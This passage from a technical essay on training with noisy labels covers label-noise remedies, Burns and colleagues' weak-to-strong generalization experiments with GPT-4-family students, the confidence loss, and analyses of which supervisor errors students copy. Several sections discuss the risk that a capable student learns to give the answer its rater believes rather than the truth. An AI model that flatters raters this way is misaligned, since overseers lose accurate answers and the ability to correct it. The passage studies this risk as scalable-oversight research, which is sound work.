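wherever η(x) exceeds one half by some margin, with positive constants c₁ and c₂, and similarly for the other class. Their method trains a network, replaces the labels that it confidently contradicts, retrains it, and gradually lowers the confidence it requires. With unlimited data and some further conditions on the network and the inputs, they prove that the student ends up agreeing with the best possible classifier on nearly all inputs. The assumption rules out World A if the animals are plainly deer.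 It might well be false there, and the labels alone would not reveal it.

### What the remedies gain

*Loss correction* uses the noise transition matrix T. The "forward" version multiplies the student's probabilities by an estimate of T before comparing them with the labels, so the student can predict the true class while the matrix accounts for the errors. This fails on a group like the deer. If workers call 5% of all deer horses, the matrix contains 5% for that mistake, but within the group every label is "horse". Those labels are far more likely if the images show horses than if they show deer with a 5% chance of being mislabeled, so the corrected student still learns "horse".

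*Sample selection* tries to find the wrong labels and train without them. In co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects the examples on which its loss is lowest to train the other. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* compares both approaches on CIFAR-100 with 35% of labels wrong. For errors near class boundaries, forward correction with the true matrix raised accuracy from 38% to 41%, while co-teaching raised it to 55%.

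Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* that selecting examples with a low loss works well only when the errors do not depend on the image. One would expect it to work poorly on errors that the network has learned, since their loss is also low. In Lim and colleagues' tests, a variant of co-teaching did worse than ordinary training under cluster-based noise, at 61% against 75%. Chen and colleagues add that even a perfect selection can fail, because it may leave no examples from the region where the labels are wrong.

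On the workers' real errors, Wei and colleagues found that sample selection helps considerably (accuracy in percent):

| Method | Random 1 | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.0 | 77.7 | 55.5 |
| Forward correction | 86.9 | 79.8 | 57.0 |
| Co-teaching | 90.3 | 83.8 | 60.4 |
| DivideMix | 95.2 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

DivideMix also uses two networks to pick out suspicious labels, but it keeps the images and learns from them as unlabelled examples. On Random 1 it comes within 0.2 points of its accuracy with correct labels. Some of its lead over standard training comes from techniques that also help on clean data, such as blending training images. But the small loss in accuracy suggests that most of the workers' mistakes lie among similar images with correct labels, and that groups like the deer are the exception.

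Recovery is harder when errors fill whole groups. The best existing method that Lim and colleagues tested uses CLIP to compare each image with its 10 to 50 nearest neighbours. At 35% noise on CIFAR-100, it scored 78% when the errors lay near class boundaries and 50% when they came in clusters. Using 100 neighbours raised the score for clustered errors to 59%, because the comparison then included images outside the mislabelled group, which is possible only when the group is small.

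Gains on Clothing1M are smaller. Chen and colleagues replaced each label with the average of a network's predictions throughout training. This added 15 points on MNIST with their synthetic errors in 40% of the labels, but only 1.6 points on Clothing1M. Zhang and colleagues' progressive method reached 74.0% on Clothing1M, compared with 68.9% for standard training.

Correct labels from an outside source could show which of the two cases applies, but their benefit depends on how one uses them. According to *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model* (2021), the usual forward-correction result on Clothing1M relied on 50,000 extra photographs with verified labels to estimate the matrix. Accuracy was 69.8%, a gain of 0.9 points. This result is weak evidence about the value of clean labels in general, because a single matrix can't represent errors that vary by image.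 Clean labels also need to include enough of the images that are likely to be mislabelled. If a mislabelled group makes up 0.5% of the images, 1,000 randomly chosen clean labels will include only about five from it.

In 2026, five years after the test on Clothing1M, class-dependent noise was still the standard assumption in research on noisy labels.

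## Large language models trained on smaller models' labels

An image classifier trained from scratch learns only from the images and their labels, so it can't tell a group of deer mislabelled as horses from a group of real horses. A language model also has information from pretraining, and may already be able to answer correctly a question that its supervisor gets wrong. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published a large set of experiments on whether a pretrained model uses that information or learns its supervisor's mistakes.

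### A small model in place of a human supervisor

Developers steer language models largely by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer, which works as long as the raters can recognise a good answer. Burns and colleagues give the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, or even whether it is safe to run. Researchers studying such a model directly would need correct answers to score it against, and by assumption nobody has them.

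Burns and colleagues therefore moved every role down a level. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, a larger model takes the place of the superhuman student, and the researchers keep the correct answers. For each task, they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of the data. This model is the supervisor, and its predictions on the other half are the *weak labels*.
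2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with good supervision.

These steps give the three accuracies used to calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR). All the models were from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The supervisor makes mistakes because it is small, and which mistakes it makes depends on the example, so its errors are closer to those of the Mechanical Turk workers than to random relabelling.

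Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect the student to do more than imitate its supervisor. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which of the student's existing representations to use, and labels with many mistakes might be enough for that.

### Results in three settings

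The first setting was a collection of 22 public datasets for natural language processing (NLP), on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment. Burns and colleagues turned them into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The second setting was chess puzzles, in which the student had to find the best next move.

The third was *reward modelling* for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions as the reward when they train the assistant. The "correct" labels here are human labellers' preferences, so they contain mistakes too.

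| Setting | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR changes little |

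Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, although they were trained only to reproduce the supervisors' answers. The margin varied considerably and was smallest in reward modelling, the setting closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues could not explain why results there were so much worse than on NLP tasks. They concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

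PGR also doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the student worse, because it compares the student with its supervisor and not with the student before fine-tuning. The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games, and a large model could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. In some pairings with a much weaker supervisor, fine-tuning on the weak labels made the student solve fewer puzzles than before, though it still did at least as well as its supervisor.

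In *bootstrapping*, the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on. With two intermediate models, this raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess, where small differences in size between supervisor and student had worked much better than large ones. It helped only slightly on NLP and not at all on reward modelling.

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred. This added 10 to 20 points of PGR, relative to a comparison model given the same extra training. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned things about good answers that a real supervisor of superhuman models could not supply.

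### Accuracy that rises and then falls

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first *epoch* (one pass through the training data). When the two models were closer in size, accuracy mostly kept rising.

The image classifiers that memorised random labels usually needed many passes through the data. Here the student had not seen any example twice when its accuracy began to fall, so memorisation is an unlikely cause. More likely, it had begun to learn a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes and apply it to new questions. The student learned the broad task first and the mistakes later, much as networks trained on random labels learn the shared pattern before the exceptions.

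Early stopping should therefore help. Stopping each run when accuracy on the correct labels was highest raised the median PGR by about 15 points on NLP and about 5 points on reward modelling, compared with the end of training. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because it needs the correct labels that the supervisor is supposed to lack. They add that choosing the best of many noisy measurements slightly exaggerates the gain.

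Developers who lack correct labels can stop training when the student best matches held-out weak labels. On NLP tasks, PGR under this rule was 10 points lower than at the best stopping point, and the rule captured only about a third of the possible gain. It tends to let training run too long because the held-out labels contain the supervisor's errors, so a student that starts to copy those errors matches the labels better.

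Agreement between the two models is further evidence that the student learns the supervisor's mistakes. In all three settings, students agreed with their supervisors on a high share of the test questions, often noticeably more than the supervisor got right. If a supervisor is right on 60% of the questions and its student agrees with it on 82%, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 22%, even if the student repeats every correct answer.

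### Larger students copied fewer errors

Larger students agreed with the supervisor less in all three of Burns and colleagues' settings, even though they have more capacity to imitate it. In the NLP setting, agreement fell most on the questions the supervisor got wrong, and the same trend appeared in the cross-entropy loss.

A pretrained model seems to have difficulty fitting the mistakes of a smaller pretrained model, at least when data is limited. Research on *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce another's outputs, had already found that such copying is surprisingly hard, even for students with ample capacity. The small model's errors are systematic, but larger students can predict fewer of them, so fewer are imitable in the sense used earlier.

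Burns and colleagues warn against expecting the same with human supervisors. Their students had not learned to predict small language models during pretraining, but future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including the person's mistakes. Such a student could learn to give the answer its rater believes, which may be easier to learn than the truth. The results may therefore be too optimistic, and the paper's tests with easily predicted errors support this concern. As a check, Burns and colleagues propose having third-grade pupils supervise a strong model.

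A second difference favouring the students is that their pretraining data probably included competent human answers, since many of the NLP tasks resemble questions that people ask and answer online. A superhuman model's pretraining data will not include superhuman answers, because nobody will have written any. To test whether the effect depends on such exposure, Burns and colleagues used image models that had learned from photographs without labels. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly labelled 56.6% of ImageNet photographs.

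| Student | Trained on AlexNet's labels | Trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed AlexNet, so a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen correct answers before. But the better student recovered a smaller share of its gap. Both students were also linear classifiers on top of a frozen network, so they had less freedom to copy AlexNet's errors than a fully fine-tuned model would have.

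### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues' most successful remedy on NLP rewards the student for keeping to its own answers. Let f(x) be the probability that the student gives to "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) the supervisor's probability. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

where CE is cross-entropy. The first term is the ordinary loss, which is lowest when the student reproduces the supervisor's probabilities. The second compares the student with a rounded version of its own prediction: f̂_t(x) is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. This term is lowest when the student is certain of the answer it already favours. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

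The sum equals ordinary cross-entropy with a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 10% and the student gives it 80%, which is above the threshold, so f̂_t(x) is 1. Ordinary training uses the supervisor's 10% as the target, which pushes the student to switch to "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 77.5%, so the student's prediction barely changes. Whenever α is above one half, the target favors the student's answer, even if the supervisor gives that answer a probability of zero.

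Burns and colleagues started α, the weight on the student's own answers, at zero and raised it steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore have the most influence early on, while the student is learning the task, and the student's own answers count for more later. Burns and colleagues also set the threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes", which prevents the student from minimizing the second term of the loss by giving the same answer to everything.

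With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student agreed with the supervisor less often, mainly because it copied fewer mistakes. In a few cases, it matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had trained on. Stopping training at the best moment also helped less, adding about 5 points of PGR instead of 15, as one would expect if the student was learning fewer of the supervisor's errors.

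The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when the two models were close in size. It also failed on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. The rule that half the answers must be "yes" requires knowing how common each answer is and is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method cannot be applied directly to writing text or code.

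A more basic limitation is that the second term contains no information about the truth. It reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether or not they are correct. This helps when the student is more capable than its supervisor, as GPT-4 was on these NLP tasks, but it also makes it harder for the supervisor's labels to correct the student's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also checked results against the correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held out GPT-4 and about half of the NLP datasets until the end.

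Burns and colleagues tried three standard defences against noisy labels: dropout, stronger penalties on large weights, and a loss function designed to resist label noise. None produced a significant improvement. They also added random errors to the weak labels, which made the supervisor harder for the students to imitate, especially early in training, but did not make the students more accurate. Most of these techniques make individual labels harder to memorise, but the students apparently did not acquire the supervisor's errors by memorising labels. Burns and colleagues had not tuned any of these methods carefully, so the failures are only weak evidence.

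### How much of the error comes from the supervisor

High agreement shows that the student and supervisor make many of the same mistakes, but not that the student learned them from the supervisor. Commenters argued over this difference in response to *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI risk on the forum LessWrong. In the dialogue, one character asks why Rolnick and colleagues' results with random labels should not make people less worried about biased human ratings.

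One commenter estimated how much of a student's error was copied, using approximate values from Burns and colleagues' graphs for NLP. The supervisor is right on about 60% of the questions. Where it is right, the student agrees with it about 90% of the time, and where it is wrong, about 70% of the time, a middle value for students of different sizes. This gives two kinds of student error:

- The student is wrong where the supervisor was right on 60% × 10% = 6% of the questions.
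- The student is wrong where the supervisor was also wrong on 40% × 70% = 28% of the questions.

The student is thus wrong on 34% of the questions, and the commenter attributed 28 of those 34 percentage points to errors learned from the supervisor. If so, copying was already the main limit on the student's accuracy. Another participant replied that larger students copy fewer mistakes, so the problem was shrinking with scale. The first commenter later added that the estimate had not been a careful analysis.

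Another reply challenged the calculation. Counting all 28 points as copied assumes that the student would have answered all of those questions correctly if trained on correct labels. But some questions are hard for any model, and two models with similar designs and training data tend to fail on the same ones. When the student and supervisor are about the same size, they make nearly the same predictions whatever labels the student learns from, so almost none of their shared errors come from the labels. A larger student makes fewer errors of its own, and that alone would reduce its agreement with the supervisor's errors.

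The reply seems right, and it also weakens the evidence that larger students are worse at imitation. A larger student may agree with fewer of the supervisor's wrong answers because it is less able to copy them, or because it would have known more of the correct answers anyway. On yes-or-no questions, a student that guessed wherever the supervisor was wrong would still match half of those wrong answers, which is 20 of the 28 points.

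A better measure of how much the weak labels hurt the student is the difference between its error and that of the same model trained on correct labels. This difference can be estimated from PGR. The student in the example answers 66% of the questions correctly, 6 points more than its supervisor. The table shows what different values of PGR would imply.

| PGR | Accuracy with correct labels | Errors that remain with correct labels | Errors due to weak labels |
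|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 94% | 6 points | 28 points |
| 25% | 84% | 16 points | 18 points |
| 50% | 72% | 28 points | 6 points |

The commenter's estimate requires the first row. Burns and colleagues report a median PGR of about 25% for the smallest supervisor with the largest student, and say that GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. The weak labels would then account for between 6 and 18 of the 34 points. This range is rough because it combines agreement figures for a middle-sized student with PGRs for the largest. It also includes any damage from a less consistent training signal, not just from copied mistakes. Still, 28 points is probably too high, though the weak labels could be responsible for about half of the student's errors.

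Another experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that the student retains what it knows even when it copies errors. They used correct labels to train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. On a selection of NLP tasks, a probe on the original pretrained model averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe averaged 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully fine-tuned on correct labels. The new probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers.

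Training on faulty labels thus made the correct answers easier for a probe to read from the model's activations, even though the model's outputs repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Someone with a modest number of correct labels might be able to recover those answers the same way. But the probe in the experiment was trained on correct labels, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find the right answers without them.

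### Later work

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has run weak-to-strong experiments with much smaller models, using a student of about 8 billion parameters and a supervisor of about 0.5 billion. The group points out that Burns and colleagues' graph shows little effect of the confidence loss at these sizes. To place its models on the graph, it assumes that GPT-4 has around 2 trillion parameters and that training data increases in proportion to model size, so the computing power used in training grows with the square of the number of parameters. Under these assumptions, training an 8-billion-parameter student would have taken about 1/60,000 of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

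The comparison is approximate, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size and developers often train recent small models on far more data than this rule implies. But it still makes the headline figure of nearly 80% harder to generalise from. The gain came from student models that were very large for their time and could already answer most of the questions correctly. A research group with ordinary resources should not expect the same gain from adding the same term to its loss.

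In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that strong students still overfit significantly to their supervisors' wrong labels. They attribute this to the students' ability to fit any labels they are given, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that larger students copy fewer errors. Both could be true if the supervisor's mistakes are easier for students to predict on some tasks than on others, or if larger students agreed with fewer errors mostly because they knew more of the answers.

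Burns and colleagues tried to discard the labels most likely to be wrong by keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate, even though the supervisor's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right.

Shi and colleagues argue that filtering leaves more accurate labels but also removes many of the difficult questions and makes the rest less varied, and that a student may need difficult questions to bring out its ability to solve them. They propose training in two stages to avoid this trade-off. Burns and colleagues' chess experiments support the concern about difficulty. Models trained only on easy puzzles, all with correct answers, improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well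 as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

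## Equally accurate labels with different kinds of error

When Burns and colleagues replaced one small supervisor with another, both the number and the kind of errors changed, so their main results cannot separate the effects of the two. In an appendix, they kept label accuracy fixed and changed only which examples were mislabeled.

### A supervisor the student can reproduce exactly

The simplest version uses SciQ, a set of science questions that Burns and colleagues had converted to yes-or-no form. They passed each question through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved the numbers, or features, that the model uses to represent it. The supervisor and the student are both linear probes on these features, but the student uses all of them and the supervisor uses only the first k. The student can therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by copying its weights for the first k features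 and setting the rest to zero.

The team trained the supervisors on 10,000 questions with correct answers, then trained the students on the supervisors' answers to another 13,000. The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors on far more test questions than the supervisors got right, so they had learned the mistakes too. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were finite and training included a mild penalty on large weights.

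The student's extra features would have helped if the labels had been correct, but here they have no use. The student can already fit every label by copying the supervisor's weights, and giving the right answer where the label is wrong does not lower the loss.

For comparison, the team took the correct answers and reversed enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. The same kind of student, trained on these labels, was substantially more accurate than the labels. No feature predicts which answers were reversed, so the errors largely cancel over 13,000 questions. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a theoretical example in which the student's accuracy also depends on the kind of error. Supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave a linear student with an error of 3 or 6, depending on which of their errors the student can represent.

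### Both kinds of error in one set of labels

Burns and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error by randomly reversing some of the answers from the supervisor that uses the first 300 features. A student with access to all the features removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the reversals.

Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of the questions, and the researchers reverse 20% of its answers. An ideal top-1 student would then do the following:

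| Supervisor's answer | Random reversal | Share of questions | Label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 64% | Right | Right |
| Right | Yes | 16% | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | No | 16% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wrong | Yes | 4% | Right | Wrong |

Half of the wrong labels come from the random reversals and half from the supervisor's mistakes. The student corrects all the errors caused by reversals but none of the supervisor's. It also gives the wrong answer on the 4% of questions where a reversal happened to correct the supervisor's mistake.

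This is probably the clearest demonstration of the difference between random and systematic errors, because one student is trained on both in the same run. A difference between separate runs might come from something else, such as the difficulty of the mislabelled questions.

The mixed case also shows how PGR can be misleading. The labels in the example are 68% accurate and the student is 80% accurate. If correct labels would have brought the student to 90%, its PGR measured against the labels is 12/22, or 55%. That is as good as many of the results on NLP tasks, yet the student has not corrected any of the supervisor's systematic errors. Similarly, a student trained by a group of inconsistent human raters could outperform the individual ratings just by averaging out their random errors.

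### Six patterns of error

For the NLP datasets, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels, each with the same number of errors as a small model's labels. The table lists the error patterns they compared and the clue a student might use to predict each one.

| Where the wrong labels fall | What could give them away |
|---|---|
| Where the small model is wrong | Whatever confuses the small model |
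| Random examples | Nothing |
| The longest prompts | Length |
| The shortest prompts | Length |
| Where the strong model is least sure | The student's own uncertainty |
| Where the strong model is most confidently right | The student's own confidence |

The "strong model" in the last two rows is the larger model trained on correct labels. PGR varied widely between the patterns, although the labels were equally accurate. How well the methods for improving on ordinary training worked also depended on the pattern.

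During training, students often improved for a while before they began to learn the small model's errors, but they learned its errors on the longest prompts much sooner. Students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout.

The errors on long prompts are easy to learn because one property, length, predicts them all. If 40% of the labels are wrong, every label on the longest 40% of prompts is reversed and every other label is correct. A language model can easily detect length, and the long prompts all train the student to reverse its answer. A small model's mistakes probably have many narrower causes, each affecting fewer examples, so the student needs more training to learn them.

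The label is "yes" for true short prompts and false long ones, so the student still has to combine length with the correct answer. A linear probe whose only features were "true" and "long" could not represent that rule. A fully fine-tuned network can, so results from linear probes may underestimate how readily a fine-tuned network learns this kind of error.

The damage that errors can do should also depend on how confident the strong model is on the questions they affect. Suppose the strong model gets 60% of its least certain questions right. If a student learns to reverse the strong model's answers, it still gets 40% right, a loss of 20 points. On questions the strong model answers confidently and correctly, the same reversal would lower accuracy by nearly 100 points.

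Burns and colleagues note that one can easily choose errors, such as random noise, that still let a student generalise well, but that these are very unlike the human errors they want to study.

### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", and then asked the student for its own answer. The student could match the supervisor perfectly by repeating one word from the prompt.

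Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 (±0.003) with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 (±0.108) with the confidence loss. The students barely improved on their supervisors, although the questions and the supervisors' accuracy were unchanged.

This happens because the loss function measures how closely the student matches the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, a student that answers every question correctly matches 60% of the labels, while one that repeats the word in the prompt matches all of them. Training therefore favors repeating the word, even if the student knows the subject.

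The confidence loss gives full weight to the student's own answers only after the first fifth of training. By then, the student has probably learned to repeat the supervisor, and the loss reinforces this repetition. The loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, though the large spread around the average suggests that the benefit was concentrated in a few of them.

### Learnable errors in models trained from scratch

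Burns and colleagues' students could draw on what they had learned in pretraining. Krestnikov (2026) removed this advantage in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training language models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained either a random error or an error produced by a false rule applied to every problem of the same type.

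For each problem, Krestnikov added up the probabilities that a model gave to the correct solution and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%, however many forms the errors take. At 86 million parameters, the share was 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with the consistent false rule (49.3% when all the compared solutions had the same length). Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for the correct solution in this experiment, even with random errors.

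The first version of the paper compared the correct solution with a single wrong one. When errors take several forms, a model that only reproduces frequencies gives the correct solution a higher probability in this comparison, because the probability of error is split among the wrong solutions. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims that depended on this comparison, including the claim that models filter out false rules more strongly when the rules take longer to describe.

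A further experiment varied how easily a model could predict the error. The wrong solutions always came from the same set of about 17 per problem, and only the method of choosing among them changed. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but the third row covers only the two smallest.

| What determines the wrong solution | Could the models learn it? | Correct solution's share |
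|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 54.5–56.8% |
| All the numbers in the problem | No | 53.2–56.1% |
| The last digits of two or three numbers | Partly | 47.6–49.2% |
| The last digit of one number | Yes | 43.1–44.7% |

The second row is the most informative. Its rule always picks the same wrong solution for the same problem, but the models could not learn the rule, and the result was nearly the same as with randomly chosen errors. This is direct evidence that the effect of an error depends on whether the student can predict it. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the rules in the last two rows use only about ten of the possible wrong solutions.

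In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong solution that the rule picks, so the last row does not show that the models came to prefer the false answer. Krestnikov notes that the correct solution's low share of the total could reflect less confidence in it rather than a shift towards the false rule.

### Errors from language-model annotators

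Experiments on more practical tasks tend to separate the causes less cleanly. Khan and Misri found that confusable wrong labels did more damage than random ones, but their confusable labels both concentrate on one wrong option and use an option that models already tend to confuse with the right answer. They did not test a fixed but arbitrary wrong option, which would separate these two factors.

*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies a real annotator's errors. A large language model marked the names of people, places and other entities in a collection of texts, and a smaller model learned from its annotations. In about 80% of the cases where the smaller model missed a name or marked only part of it, the larger model had also made an error at that spot. The figure was 63% where the smaller model marked text that was not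 a name and 55% where it put a name in the wrong category.

Some passages are hard for any model, so these figures overstate how much the smaller model learned from its supervisor. The differences between error types are still suggestive. An annotator that always leaves out a certain kind of name or cuts off titles makes a mistake that is easy to learn from examples.

### Supervisors that rely on the background

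A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in most of the training data but not in general. In Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs, waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. The background does not match the bird in 5% of the original training photographs. A supervisor trained on this dataset may learn to classify birds by background, and it will then make most of its mistakes on photographs where the two don't match.

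In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) tested weak-to-strong training on Waterbirds and three similar datasets. They used pairs of pretrained image models and trained only a classifier on top of each frozen model. They varied the share of minority examples separately in the supervisor's training data and in the photographs it labelled for the student.

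When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student's gain over it increased as the student's data became more balanced. When the supervisor had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students outperformed it on equally unbalanced data, but their advantage shrank as minority examples were added to balance their data, even though this is a standard remedy for spurious correlations.

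A likely reason is that the extra examples reveal the supervisor's rule. If a duck on a lake is labeled "waterbird", the label fits both the bird and the background, so a student with a good representation of birds can learn from the bird. If a duck in a forest is labeled "landbird", only the background explains the label. Each such photograph gives the student more evidence for the supervisor's mistaken rule. It also makes the labels less accurate overall, so this experiment, unlike the tests on SciQ, does not separate the effect of the kind of error from the effect of the number of errors.

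Liu and colleagues also analyse a regression problem in which they can calculate the effect. Let η_s be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, η_u its share of the student's data and η_t its share of the test data. If the two models represent the groups in completely different ways and the student has plenty of data, the spurious correlation adds an error proportional to

(η_t − η_s)² for the supervisor, and (η_u − η_s)² for the student

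with the same constant in both. The student's error does not depend on the test data because, in this case, the student cannot represent the difference between the groups that the supervisor uses. It learns the supervisor's average behaviour over its own data. That average is most reliable when the mix of groups matches the one the supervisor learned from, much as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data.

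With shares of 40% for the supervisor, 10% for the student and 50% in the test, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.09. The student picks up less of the random noise in the supervisor's original labels, which gives it a separate advantage. But if the groups differ enough in the supervisor's representation, the spurious correlation outweighs that advantage, and the student does worse than its supervisor no matter how many labels it gets.

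As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about. They also replace cross-entropy with a loss of (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the student's probability for the label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. This loss never exceeds 1/q, so a label to which the student gives a probability near zero has limited influence. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, group shares and models, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset.

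When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, the retraining worked partly by discarding minority examples, where the supervisor was most often wrong. The retraining doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to, but the student must be less confident about the supervisor's wrong answers than about the supervisor's correct ones. A student that has learned to repeat an answer from the prompt would be confident about both.

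### From constructed errors to human ones

These experiments show that students can learn different things from equally accurate sets of labels. They do not show where human errors fall between random and systematic. Human ratings contain both slips and shared misconceptions, so the mixed SciQ labels may be the closest match. If so, a student trained on many ratings would reproduce the misconceptions but not the slips.

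If future models predict people as well as Burns and colleagues expect, a model's own estimate of what the rater believes would serve the same purpose as the supervisor's answer in the test prompt. Without such an estimate, the test would seem artificial, since nobody tells a model in advance how a rater will judge its answer. Saying what is true and saying what the rater believes lead to the same answer on most questions, but where they differ, training on the label reinforces saying what the rater believes.

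The main difference is that the student's estimate would be imperfect, and its error rate depends heavily on how imperfect. Suppose raters are wrong on 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions, and an ideal student can identify a group of questions, making up a tenth of the set, on which the raters are wrong 90% of the time. On the rest, the raters are wrong about 12% of the time, and the student can't tell which answers are wrong. A top-1 student then gives the wrong answer on the identified tenth and the right answer on the rest, so its error rate is 10%, half that of the raters. If it could predict all their mistakes, its error rate would be 20%, the same as theirs.

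Better models will probably be better at both answering questions and predicting raters, so greater capability alone does not determine which rule a student will learn. A student is most likely to learn the raters' mistakes on subjects where people have written far more about a popular belief than about its correction.

There is some evidence that a stated belief can influence a model even when no label rewards agreement with it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of getting correct answers from a language model without labels for the task, or with labels only for an easier one. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one solution, picked at random, most methods lost more than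 10 percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation in one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

Canavan and colleagues also tested the methods with a prompt asking whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers did not test weak-to-strong training, but they note that its confidence losses resemble some of the methods they tested.

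## Which errors pass to a linear student

On the SciQ questions, linear probes copied their supervisor's mistakes but removed most of the random reversals. We can calculate exactly which errors students this simple will learn. The calculation uses squared error instead of the share of wrong answers, so supervisor and student now answer with numbers. A supervisor that answers 3 when the correct answer is 1 has a squared error of 4.

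### The part of an error that a student can represent

Suppose every input has three properties, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the others. The correct answer is u. The student can see u and z but not v, and can learn any function of the form a·u + b·z. It has a choice of two supervisors:

- Supervisor A answers u + z. Its error is z, so its mean squared error is 1.
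- Supervisor B answers u + 2v. Its error is 2v, so its mean squared error is 4.

With unlimited labels from A, the student learns u + z and inherits A's full error of 1. With labels from B, the best it can learn is u, because 2v averages to zero whatever u and z are. Its error is then 0, so the less accurate supervisor trains the better student. A student with v as an input would inherit B's full error of 4.

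In the general case, we can treat each function of the input as a vector whose squared length is the average of its square. Two functions are perpendicular if their product averages zero, as is true of any two of u, z and v. The functions that a linear student can represent form a flat space S, which in the example is the plane of all a·u + b·z. Training on squared error with unlimited labels finds the function in S closest to the supervisor, which is called the supervisor's *orthogonal projection* onto S.

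Let f be the correct answer and e the supervisor's error, so that the supervisor answers f + e. Write P for the projection onto S, and Q for what the projection leaves out, so that every function h equals Ph + Qh. The student learns Pf + Pe. By Pythagoras' theorem,

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qf‖²

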